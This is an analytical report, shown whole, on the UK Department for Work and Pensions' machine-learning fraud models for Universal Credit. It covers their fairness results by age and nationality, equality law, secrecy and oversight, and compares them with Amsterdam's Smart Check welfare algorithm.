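Even then, people in group B with correct claims fare worse. The model wrongly flags 750 of their 7,000 claims, or 10.7%, compared with 6.25% in group A. The reason is arithmetical. If e is the share of a group's claims that are incorrect, r the share of flags that are right, and c the share of incorrect claims that the model catches, then:

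share of correct claims wrongly flagged = e/(1 − e) × (1 − r)/r × c

If r and c are the same for both groups, the group with the higher e must have a larger share of its correct claims flagged, unless the model never flags a correct claim. When the groups' error rates differ, an imperfect model cannot treat them equally on every measure, so DWP has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

### The July 2025 fairness assessment

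DWP analysed requests for advances that the model scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. If someone had made several requests, the analysts picked one at random. For each group, they calculated how often the model flagged a request as high risk and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral.

DWP published only ratios, not the underlying rates. A ratio of 2 means an outcome was twice as likely in one group as in the comparison group, which was always the group with the most requests. DWP called a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25, and it tested whether each difference could be due to chance.

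| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16-24 | Aged 35-44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25-34 | Aged 35-44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45-54 | Aged 35-44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55-65 | Aged 35-44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35-44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
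| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

Among the sizeable age groups, people aged 55 to 65 show the clearest sign of over-referral. The model flagged their requests 2.8 times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, but the flags were right only 58% as often. Together, these ratios mean that flags led to about 1.6 times as many refusals per request. The model therefore had some basis for flagging this group more often, but far too little to justify 2.8 times as many checks.

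DWP advises caution about the figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data. People of that age can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from Tax Credits. DWP did not publish the share of requests flagged in each age group, but the figure still puts an upper limit on it for younger groups. The model cannot have flagged more than 100% of the oldest group's requests, so it flagged at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 and less than 6% of those from people aged 55 to 65. The disparities are large, but most people in every age group below 66 were not flagged.

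The result for non-UK nationals resembles the second version of the example. The model flagged their requests more than twice as often as those of UK nationals, and staff refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than the age results, although non-UK nationals were still about 2.3 times as likely to have a request flagged and then approved.

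It also depends on staff judging everyone's evidence equally well. If caseworkers are more likely to refuse an honest applicant with unfamiliar foreign documents, the model's flags will look more accurate for non-UK nationals than they are. Hiding the risk score from caseworkers does not prevent this.

### What DWP counted as consistent

DWP's main test was whether the two ratios for a group were both above 1 or both below 1. If both were above 1, the group was referred more often and its referrals were also correct more often. DWP called either result consistent and took it as a sign of a good outcome, reasoning that consistent results suggest the model flags a group in line with how common fraud is among the group's requests.

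But the share of flags that are right does not measure how common fraud is in the whole group. In the second version of the example, the model flagged group B exactly in proportion to the group's errors, yet the results would fail DWP's test because flags for group B were no more accurate than flags for group A.

The test can also miss a real problem. DWP judged the result for couples to be good because both ratios were below 1. But even if every flag on a single claimant was right, only 24% of the flags on couples were right, so at least three-quarters of the flagged couples had their requests approved. DWP's closing assessment also refers to a "higher referral rate" for couples and people reporting an illness, but its own tables show lower rates for both groups.

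DWP could assess fairness better with data it already collects. Staff check a random sample of the requests that the model scores as low risk, so analysts could estimate, for each large group, how common fraud is and what share of legitimate requests the model wrongly flags (the false positive rate). In July 2025 DWP was asked in Parliament whether it collects data on errors and false positives. In a reply published by UK Parliament, Andrew Western said DWP did not use the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool" and referred to the fairness assessment, which does not give a false positive rate.

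### Why DWP tested only one protected characteristic

The nine protected characteristics are age, sex, race, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about equality. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people give an answer other than "prefer not to say", because those who answer may differ from those who do not. Too few of the people flagged by the Advances model answered to meet that threshold, but DWP could still test age because it has everyone's date of birth.

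The threshold is a sensible precaution against misleading statistics, but it leaves DWP with no results for most legally protected characteristics. DWP could instead publish results with a clear warning or survey a random sample of the people affected. Surprisingly, DWP could not test for sex, even though its regular statistics count the men and women on Universal Credit. This may be because many of the flagged requests came from claims that never went into payment and so never reached those statistics.

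DWP analysed nationality, couples and reported illness to understand the model better, and warned that none of them could serve as a proxy for a protected characteristic. That is fair for couples, who may not be married, and for illness, since many illnesses are not legally disabilities, but it is wrong for nationality. DWP wrote that the Equality Act mentions nationality without making it a protected characteristic, but section 9 of the Act defines race, which is protected, as including nationality.

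The result for non-UK nationals is therefore very crude evidence about race in the legal sense. It puts a French nurse and a Sudanese refugee in the same group, and cannot show how the model treats British people of different ethnic backgrounds. DWP also could not test combinations of protected characteristics, so it could have missed a problem that mainly affected older women, for example.

Testing the selection model should be easier. Everyone who goes through a Targeted Case Review has been on Universal Credit for at least six months, so DWP has had more time to ask the equality questions. It could also ask them again after a review and make clear that the answers would not affect the claim.

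### Earlier findings and the 2026 letter

DWP had found disparities in the Advances model by February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP released an 11-page internal analysis to Public Law Project under freedom of information law. The analysis found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic tested: age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had not tested race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

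DWP blacked out the details of its analysis, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities the model flagged more often, or whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly flagged. It said this was to stop people gaming the system. DWP concluded that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination and planned to repeat the analysis every quarter. According to Computer Weekly, the document did not discuss automation bias.

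The 2024 analysis seems to have treated its data on illness and relationships as evidence about disability and marital status. DWP rejected that approach in 2025, which made its claims more accurate but left it with only one acknowledged protected characteristic.

Outside pressure helped to make the later results public. The Public Accounts Committee had recommended that DWP report to Parliament every year on how its data analytics affect protected groups and vulnerable claimants. DWP's 2024 annual report mentioned a fairness analysis but did not publish the results. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* called this "weak compliance". Public Law Project reported that the committee later concluded DWP had "not yet done enough" to understand the impact of machine learning, and that DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias.

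DWP sent the committee an "effectiveness assessment" of the Advances model with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The committee published the letter, dated 10 July, on 3 September. A model can be effective at finding fraud and still wrongly flag far more people in one group than another. No fairness results for a retrained Advances model appear to be public, so it is unclear whether retraining has reduced the disparities.

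### "Reasonable and proportionate"

DWP concluded in July 2025 that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that continuing to use the Advances model was "reasonable and proportionate". It said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, then repeat the analysis. It described retraining as a normal part of maintaining a model.

DWP's strongest argument was that, without some way to target checks, it would have to ask everyone to prove their circumstances before paying an advance, which would delay money for many honest people. DWP also stressed that a member of staff decides every flagged case. Flagged requests that staff approved had a median payment delay one day longer than requests that no fraud control had picked out.

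The human decision protects people from a wrong refusal, but it doesn't spread the checks more evenly across groups. The median delay of one day is reassuring for a typical case, but the delay could have been much longer in the slowest cases. DWP also did not publish the delays by group, so some groups may have waited longer than others.

Caroline Selman of Public Law Project questioned the model's claimed benefits, telling Civil Service World that DWP's case for it rests partly on the scale of the fraud and the model's effectiveness. The model's direct savings of a few million pounds over three years are small compared with the £800 million that DWP paid out in advances in 2024-25 alone. DWP argued in its letter to MPs that improvements to its controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. That may be true, but DWP did not say how much of this was due to the model.

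Big Brother Watch wants DWP to pause any model with unexplained disparities. Public Law Project goes further, saying that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The published results support the concern about older people most strongly. The model flagged people who reported an illness only about a third as often as others, so the results do not show that it over-referred ill people in the same way. However, those flags were correct much less often, and reported illness is not the same as disability.

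Pausing the model would also have risks, because DWP might replace it with cruder rules that nobody had tested for fairness. Evidence that the old rules found a similar amount of fraud with smaller disparities between groups would be a better reason to pause.

DWP cannot simply apply its conclusion to the selection model and needs to weigh that model's benefits and harms separately. A needless check on an advance typically delays a payment by a day, whereas a needless review takes weeks and is much more intrusive. Reviews also save much more money for each incorrect claim found.

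### The Independent Monitoring Authority's decision

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) checks whether UK public bodies respect the rights that EU citizens kept after Brexit. It looked into the Advances model after hearing concerns that people of certain nationalities were more likely to have their Universal Credit suspended. On 6 August 2026 it decided to take no further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

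The authority visited DWP and saw classified information. It was satisfied that "nationality, or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that DWP has effective safeguards against unnecessary bias. It also discussed the fairness assessment with DWP and drew on work by the National Audit Office and the Information Commissioner's Office. It concluded that EU citizens protected by the Brexit agreements, and those from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, face no increased risk of disadvantage from the use of machine learning in advances.

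The authority's decision is reassuring because the authority saw evidence that most critics have not. But leaving nationality out of a model does not guarantee equal results, and DWP's figures show that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. These figures do not separate EU citizens from other foreign nationals, so they do not contradict the authority's decision. The authority may have seen separate results for EU citizens, but its decision does not mention any. The decision covers only the Advances model, so it does not clear the selection model.

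### How bias could enter review selection

A model can treat nationalities differently even if nationality is not one of its inputs, because other facts can act as proxies for it. For example, a model might flag 6% of claims from people with a short UK work history and 1% of all other claims. If half of foreign claimants and a tenth of British claimants have a short work history, the model would flag 3.5% of foreign claimants and 1.5% of British ones. The ratio, about 2.3, is close to what DWP found for the Advances model.

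A proxy can be a useful predictor, so removing every proxy could make a model much less accurate. DWP can test this by removing one input at a time and measuring the effect on accuracy and on the gap between groups. If accuracy barely changes and the gap shrinks a lot, DWP has little reason to keep the input.

DWP's other explanation for the disparities in advances is that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so many of the requests recorded for a group may come from people outside it. This is plausible for advances, where a criminal may invent an identity to get a quick payment. It is less convincing for reviews, which cover claims that DWP has been paying for months and look for honest mistakes as well as fraud.

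Bias in past reviews can also pass to the model through the feedback loop that selective checking creates. Disability and poor English can add to the problem by making it harder for people to respond to a review. Suppose 20% of claims are incorrect in each of two groups, but in one group 10% of people with correct claims miss the deadline and lose their award. If DWP labels those closures "incorrect", that group's error rate will appear to be 28%, and the model will select more of its members for a process they already find difficult.

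At a hearing that also covered Targeted Case Reviews, MPs raised the risk that AI could learn bias from past cases. DWP acknowledged bias in its AI but said the system was still at an early stage of learning, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. More training will reduce this bias only if the new data are less skewed than the old data.

The hardest cases to judge are complex but honest claims. A self-employed parent with childcare costs, a health condition and a lodger has many more details that can go out of date than someone with one steady job and a fixed rent. If each detail has a 2% chance of being wrong, a claim with five details has about a 10% chance of containing an error and one with fifteen has a 26% chance, even if both claimants are equally careful. DWP may also have made some of the errors itself.

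A model that flagged the second claim more often would be predicting accurately. It could still place a heavier burden on disabled people or on ethnic groups with larger families, whose claims tend to have more parts. Retraining the model would not solve this, because the error rates do differ. DWP could reduce the burden by asking only about the details most likely to be wrong, or by making it easier to keep those details up to date.

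### Indirect discrimination and the equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 applies to DWP when it selects claims for review. Under the Act, a practice applied to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Using a model to select claims could be such a practice. Preventing overpayments is a legitimate aim, so a case would probably depend on the size of the disadvantage and whether DWP could achieve much the same result while causing less disadvantage.

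A claimant would not have to explain how the model produced a disparity. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had lower pass rates in a test for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not need to prove the reason. This matters for machine learning because even the developers may struggle to explain a difference. But a claimant would still need evidence that the disparity exists, and DWP holds most of that evidence.

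If the selection model used age as an input, that could also be direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Organisations generally cannot justify direct discrimination, but age is an exception, so DWP could defend using it by showing that doing so is proportionate. That would be harder if the model's flags were right only about half as often for older people as for younger people.

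Judges can also intervene on grounds outside equality law. Public bodies must consider relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. According to an article on Local Government Lawyer, proxies used in building an algorithm could bring irrelevant factors into the final decision, which may be unlawful.

The public sector equality duty applies even if nobody has shown discrimination. Before DWP adopts a policy and while it carries the policy out, it must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. This includes making a serious effort to find out the policy's likely results, although the duty does not require those results to be equal.

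In a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty because they had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. They had to check even though there was no clear evidence of bias. DWP is in a stronger position with the Advances model because it has carried out fairness analyses. For the selection model, it would need to show that it has made reasonable efforts to check for bias, including bias related to characteristics on which it has poor data.

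DWP carried out an equality impact assessment before introducing the Advances model. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), Western refused to publish the assessment in December 2024, saying that publishing it would make the model less effective at preventing fraud. Carrying out an assessment does not show that DWP met the duty, because that depends on what officials considered and how carefully.

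### The scale of a mistake

Mark Bennett, one of the academics who interviewed claimants about the reviews, has warned about the scale of any mistake the model makes. He joined the Administrative Fairness Lab in March 2025, according to his University of York staff profile.

The numbers support his concern. A prejudiced review agent who completes one case a day might mistreat a couple of hundred people in a year, while a flawed model could affect the selection of every claim it scores. If DWP carried out a million reviews at a hit rate of 28%, 720,000 of them would find nothing wrong. A flaw that raised one group's share of those 720,000 reviews from 10% to 15% would put another 36,000 of its members through a needless review, even if the total number of reviews stayed the same.

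DWP could also score people who never face a review. It already does this in Housing Benefit, where a tool called the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative gives every recipient a risk score, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*. A Universal Credit model that scored the whole caseload could therefore repeatedly select people in one group for review while repeatedly missing underpaid people in another.

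A single model that scores many claims is easier to test and correct than thousands of individual officials. Detecting a difference between a 28% hit rate in one group and 20% in another would take about 450 reviews from each, by the usual statistical standard. In a test of 8,000 reviews, a group that made up 6% of cases would supply 480. The live test could reveal a serious disparity before DWP used the model more widely, provided DWP recorded the right characteristics and also reviewed enough randomly chosen claims to see whom the model was missing.

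## What is kept secret and who can check the model

DWP refuses to publish the criteria it uses to select claims for review. It has also withheld much of the technical detail of its Advances model because it believes the information could help people defraud it, according to Civil Service World. DWP has some reason to worry, since in the first year and a half after it let people apply for advances online, it suspected that about 100,000 claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, were fraudulent.

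### The argument for secrecy

DWP has not set out its reasoning in full, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Some people whose claims are wrong would find out the criteria.
2. They could change what they tell DWP so that the system no longer picked them.
3. Their claims would still be wrong afterwards.
4. The money lost in this way would matter more than the benefits of openness.

The first premise applies mainly to fraud, because someone who does not know that her claim is wrong has no reason to avoid a check. Fraud accounted for four-fifths of the money overpaid in Universal Credit in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office. But DWP's broad definition of fraud includes people who kept quiet about a few weekend shifts, and few of them are likely to study a technical document.

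Whether claimants could adapt depends on which facts the model uses. An employee cannot easily change pay figures that come from her employer, but a self-employed claimant reports his own. If DWP announced that it reviewed people who reported identical earnings for twelve months, a dishonest claimant could vary his figures by a few pounds.

The third premise is sometimes false, because claimants can avoid a review by correcting their claim. If claimants knew that a long period without a reported change could lead to a review, some would check their details and report a new partner or a lower rent. Others would report something trivial and carry on as before.

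The fourth premise is about how much money DWP would lose by publishing a rule. Suppose a rule finds 1,000 incorrect claims a year, 600 of them dishonest, and DWP saves its usual £4,800 on each. If publishing the rule let one in ten of the dishonest claimants escape detection, DWP would lose about £290,000 a year. If nine in ten escaped, it would lose about £2.6 million. DWP has published no estimate of the share who would escape. Random reviews also limit the damage, since nobody can adapt a claim to avoid them, and DWP would see from their results if a published rule had stopped working.

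The argument is weaker for reviews than for advances. An applicant whose advance is refused can apply again, so a criminal with several false identities can learn what works by trial and error. Reviews cover claims at least six months old, which makes such experiments much slower.

### Which information would help a fraudster

The argument works best for the exact rules and weights, but DWP could publish other information without revealing them.

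| Information | Value to a fraudster | Value to everyone else | Published for the Advances model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules and weights | High | Experts could reproduce the scores | No |
| Types of data used | Usually low | Shows whether the model uses health, nationality or likely proxies | Barely |
| Number of cases flagged | Very low | Shows how many people the model affects | No |
| Accuracy | Very low | Shows whether the model beats the alternatives | Yes, compared with random checks |
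| Results by group | Low | Shows who bears the extra checks | Yes, for four characteristics |

The hardest decision is whether to publish the list of data the model uses. Claimants already know that earnings, savings, rent and partners affect their awards, so confirming that a model uses them tells claimants little. A precise list is riskier because someone who learned that DWP checked one particular credit file for undeclared partners might keep a partner's name off it. DWP could publish broad categories and confirm whether it uses sensitive data, while keeping the individual fields secret.

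Publishing results by group could help someone who invents an identity, because they could choose an age that the model rarely flags. The results would be little help to a real claimant, whose date of birth DWP already has. DWP at first withheld these results for the Advances model but published them in July 2025. It could now compare that model's accuracy before and after publication. If accuracy did not fall, DWP would find it hard to justify withholding the same kind of results for the selection model.

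The model's accuracy is the easiest information to justify publishing. Knowing that the model works, say, three times as well as random selection would not help someone make a fraudulent claim. DWP already publishes the hit rate for its reviews, and a separate figure for claims chosen with the model's help would be no more sensitive.

### Transparency records

The government has a standard form for publishing this kind of information, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Ministers introduced it in 2021, and central government departments have had to use it since 2024, although no law requires them to.

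DWP published its record for the Advances model on 16 December 2025. The record describes the model's purpose, the role of caseworkers and how the model performs against random checks. DWP withheld 17 fields, citing section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose release could hinder the prevention or detection of crime.

Some of the omissions are easy to defend, because details of the model's architecture and data processing might help someone attack it. It is much harder to see how a fraudster would use the quantity of training data, or information on whether those data were complete and representative. DWP also withheld the scale of the model's use, which outsiders would need to work out how often caseworkers reject its flags. The model's name is withheld too, although the record is headed "Universal Credit Advances Model". The withheld name may be an internal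 one, but the omission suggests that DWP did not consider each field separately.

Caroline Selman of Public Law Project told Civil Service World that the standard uses the same exemptions as freedom of information law but does not offer the same ways to complain. She saw a risk that departments were "marking their own homework". Someone could request the missing fields under the Freedom of Information Act and challenge a refusal, but that can take many months.

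It is unclear whether the selection model has a record. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the scheme, asks departments twice a year to identify new tools, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026). A recent test could therefore go without a record for months even if DWP followed the process. If DWP used the Advances record as a template, the new record would confirm that staff make the decisions but leave out most of what an outsider needs to check the model.

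### What other channels have produced

Freedom of information requests have revealed a good deal about DWP's systems, but usually in pieces. Currie and Spring needed 51 requests for their account of DWP's data matching, and the two data protection assessments for Targeted Case Reviews arrived heavily redacted. A UK Constitutional Law Association post, quoted in the Rightsnet thread *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, said that DWP assesses all Universal Credit claims older than six months and picks a sample for review, but that it was "not, at present, very clear how this process operates".

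To withhold information about fraud under the Act, DWP must show that releasing it would be likely to harm the prevention or detection of crime, then weigh that harm against the public interest in openness. This means DWP must consider weights, data, accuracy and results separately, much as in the table.

DWP would also have to explain why a rule about detecting crime protects the way it selects claims for review, since it says reviews are not meant to detect deception. It could reply that reviews uncover fraud anyway. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the model's weights secret, but not for withholding the number of people in the test.

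Parliamentary questions are quicker, but ministers can choose how narrowly to answer. The October 2026 reply to Ben Spencer, published by UK Parliament, contained none of the figures he asked for. An MP can ask again or complain, but cannot easily force a minister to provide the data.

In letters to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP disclosed the Advances model's small savings, provided an assessment of the model's effectiveness and revealed the live test. DWP seems to disclose more when its most senior official has to answer to a persistent group of MPs than when a member of the public asks.

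### The test compared with the Advances model

DWP began using the Advances model in May 2022. It published the first detailed fairness results in July 2025 and the transparency record in December 2025. It published the savings figures after its hearing before the committee in December 2025. The public debate about whether to use the model therefore came after caseworkers had been checking its flags for more than three years.

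The selection model has become publicly known during its test, when criticism could still affect whether and how DWP adopts it. DWP deserves some credit for this improvement. But people outside DWP know little more than that the model exists and helps staff choose claims. They know much more about the Advances model, including its accuracy, savings and effects on several groups.

DWP could publish the test's design now. It cannot be expected to publish final results while the test is still running, and early figures could mislead. But officials presumably knew before scoring the first claim roughly how many claims they would include, which types of data the model used and what they would compare it with. Publishing this plan would stop DWP from choosing a more flattering measure of success after seeing the results.

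Early publication matters because DWP's reassurances have sometimes been incomplete. After the committee criticised its use of machine learning in January 2025, DWP insisted there was nothing to worry about, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The fairness assessment published that July showed that the Advances model flagged older people far more often than the outcomes justified.

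### The Public Accounts Committee

The committee can summon officials, demand documents and publish its conclusions. The government normally replies to each recommendation but can reject it. The committee cannot order DWP to change or stop a model.

The committee worked on two relevant inquiries in 2026. The first, on benefit fraud and error, followed the December 2025 hearing with DWP. In February, the committee reported that DWP's plans should be more "stretching" and paid too little attention to officials' mistakes, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*. DWP rejected a more ambitious target but accepted that it had more to do on sharing data across government (Dunton, 2026, *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target*).

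DWP aims to reduce overpayments to 2.8% of spending by 2028-29. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked in his *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (21 May 2026) whether 2.8% was the lowest achievable rate, what DWP would do about official error, and how it would share data with the Department for Education. These questions were about reducing losses, not about openness or machine learning. DWP replied on 24 June.

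The second inquiry covered data analytics across government. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) describes the report of 27 March, in which the committee criticised departments for using too little of this technology and being too secretive about what they did use. The committee found 125 transparency records, up from 33 a year earlier, but only 11 mentioned fraud. DSIT admitted that some expected records were missing. The committee recommended that DSIT make all government bodies comply and keep improving its guidance, so that they disclose as much as possible without helping fraudsters.

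The government agreed and said it had already implemented the recommendation. By then it had published more than 130 records. But its claim that the records were complete covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and excluded those of their associated public bodies. The claim does not cover a test that began later, and it depends on departments reporting their own tools. Calling the recommendation "implemented" is generous, because no one independently checks for missing records.

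The government also agreed to require public bodies to describe their counter-fraud work in their annual reports, but refused to publish their individual savings targets. HM Treasury argued that departments would set bolder targets in private, which is a separate argument from keeping information from fraudsters. Officials may well be more ambitious when failure is less embarrassing, but outsiders then cannot check whether they met their targets. DWP could use the same argument to keep its success criteria for the selection model private.

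The committee also recommended a review of the laws that limit data analytics, including a ban on profiling individuals. The review could lead to wider use of personal data, and the government promised to complete it by March 2027. The ban is in the law that governs the National Fraud Initiative, which matches records between organisations. The ban probably does not restrict DWP's scoring of its own claims.

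On 17 June, Clifton-Brown wrote to the departments about their response, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretaries at HM Treasury* (2026). The departments sent a joint letter on 4 August, which the committee published in September. The committee could use Healey's letter to ask about this model in particular, starting with the size of the test and the results by group.

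### The National Audit Office

The National Audit Office has a legal right to see the government documents it needs for its work, so it can examine a model's weights or test results without making them public. This makes it one of the bodies best placed to check the selection model while respecting DWP's concerns about fraud. The Independent Monitoring Authority has already seen classified information about the Advances model, so DWP accepts confidential scrutiny in some cases.

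The auditors cannot make DWP act on what they find. The head of the office has qualified the audit opinion on DWP's accounts for 38 years in a row because of the level of fraud and error. Since 2018-19, the office has also objected to DWP blaming claimants for some errors that DWP could have spotted in its own records, but DWP still does so.

The auditors have generally encouraged DWP to use more of this technology. In October 2025, they recommended that it build on its existing data analytics and explore how newer tools could help with fraud and error, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

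A year later, on 21 October 2026, the National Audit Office published *DWP's approach to innovation*, a broader study of how DWP tries out new ideas. The auditors reviewed DWP's culture, attitude to risk and methods of evaluation, and looked at six examples, including trials in jobcentres and the use of AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing. They found signs that such experiments were improving productivity and customer service, and approved of DWP's practice of piloting ideas and refining them before wider use.

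They also concluded that DWP applied good practice inconsistently and needed a culture in which staff felt confident to try new things "within clear boundaries". They wrote that innovation must not compromise DWP's duty to follow the law, protect sensitive data and pay people reliably. Clear boundaries are partly meant to encourage more experiments, because staff who know the limits need not fear crossing them by accident.

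The office's overview of the study supports pilots but does not mention the selection model, so it does not assess this pilot. A small test is safer than putting a new model straight into full use. Clear limits for the selection model's test could include a maximum number of reviews, a rule for excluding people at serious risk of harm, and a level of disparity between groups that would stop the test.

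### The regulators and the courts

The Information Commissioner enforces both data protection and freedom of information law. The Commissioner can demand information from DWP, audit how it uses personal data and order it to stop unlawful processing. The Commissioner also decides complaints about refused information requests and can order disclosure, subject to appeal. DWP must assess the risks before starting high-risk processing of personal data, but it does not have to publish the assessment. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the Commissioner.

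The Equality and Human Rights Commission can assess whether DWP has met the public sector equality duty and issue a notice requiring it to comply. It can also investigate suspected discrimination. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into DWP's treatment of some disabled people during health assessments for benefits, so it is willing to use its powers against the department. It would have a stronger basis to examine the selection model if DWP published results by group or shared them privately.

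Courts can declare the use of a model unlawful, but only if someone brings a case. They must usually do so promptly and within three months, which is difficult for a claimant who does not know that a model was involved. Once a case is under way, the department must give the court a full and accurate account of the relevant facts, so litigation can reveal information that a freedom of information request did not.

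A legal challenge can also change policy without a judgment. In 2020 the Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applications by risk after campaigners challenged it in court, partly over its use of nationality. The case is a useful precedent for the selection model because the visa tool also directed officials' attention and left the final decision to them. But the campaigners knew that the tool used nationality, and nobody outside DWP has comparable information about the selection model.

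### What a claimant can find out

There is no sign that DWP tells claimants when the model has helped select their claims. The review message posted on Scope's forum gave no reason for the review, although it dates from July 2025 and may have nothing to do with the model. The new rules on automated decisions would require DWP to tell people only if selection counted as a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement.

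The agent may not know about the model's role either. DWP sensibly hides it from caseworkers who check advances, and if it does the same with agents, a claimant who asks her agent why DWP picked her will get no useful answer.

A claimant can ask DWP for a copy of their personal data, which would normally include any risk score. However, the Data Protection Act 2018 has an exemption for government systems that assess the risk of unlawful claims on public money. DWP can withhold a person's risk classification if disclosing it would stop the system working effectively. It would have a good case for refusing while a review was open, since a dishonest claimant could use the score to judge how much DWP suspected. Its case would be weaker if it refused to confirm that it had used a model.

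Challenging the selection is even harder. A claimant can appeal if the review changes her award, but the tribunal will decide what she was entitled to, not whether DWP should have reviewed her. If the review finds nothing wrong, she has no decision to appeal. For advances, DWP offers the standard appeal against payment decisions and has "no distinct process for the model".

She could still complain to DWP and then to the Independent Case Examiner, or take a data protection complaint to the Information Commissioner. Jane, the Bristol claimant, eventually succeeded by complaining. She did not need to know how DWP had selected her because she could show that it had broken its own rules. Someone who suspects that a model singled her out because of her age or nationality has no such evidence and cannot get it from her own file, because one claim cannot show a pattern.

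Selman argues that people should know if an automated tool is used "in some way" in a decision about them. For the live test, DWP could tell each claimant after the review whether the model helped to select the claim. Telling claimants then could not affect how they or the agent behaved during the review, and it would not show a fraudster how to avoid the next one.

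## What similar models did in other countries

Amsterdam has been much more open than DWP about its similar model, Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications for investigation. When journalists asked for the documents, code and data, the city complied immediately, and it later ran tests on its confidential records for them. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists had to trust the totals the city sent back, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

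### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening. It wanted fewer, more accurate investigations. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

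The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, previous benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. It sent any application with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact raised or lowered a score. They left out sex and nationality, and avoided postcodes because these can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They also dropped age after the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected.

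The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### The attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam decided that Smart Check would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in every group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

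The first version failed. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. But Dutch applicants fared worse on another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40% for them and 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

The developers responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 non-Western and 100 Western cases, and investigators labelled 60 of the non-Western cases and 50 of the Western cases as worth investigating. A developer can count each of those 60 non-Western cases as 0.92 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.125. Each of the 50 labelled Western cases would count as 1.1, and each of the other 50 as 0.9. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 55%, so there is no longer an overall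 link between nationality and the label in the data.

On past applications, the correction almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the new version was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the difference between groups in how often flags were wrong, and it made the model less fair to parents. The city had not checked the results for parents.

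The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who or what flagged applications | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, past applications | About equal | Men, much as before |
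| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

### The pilot on live applications

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model in 2023. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction (see the table's last row).

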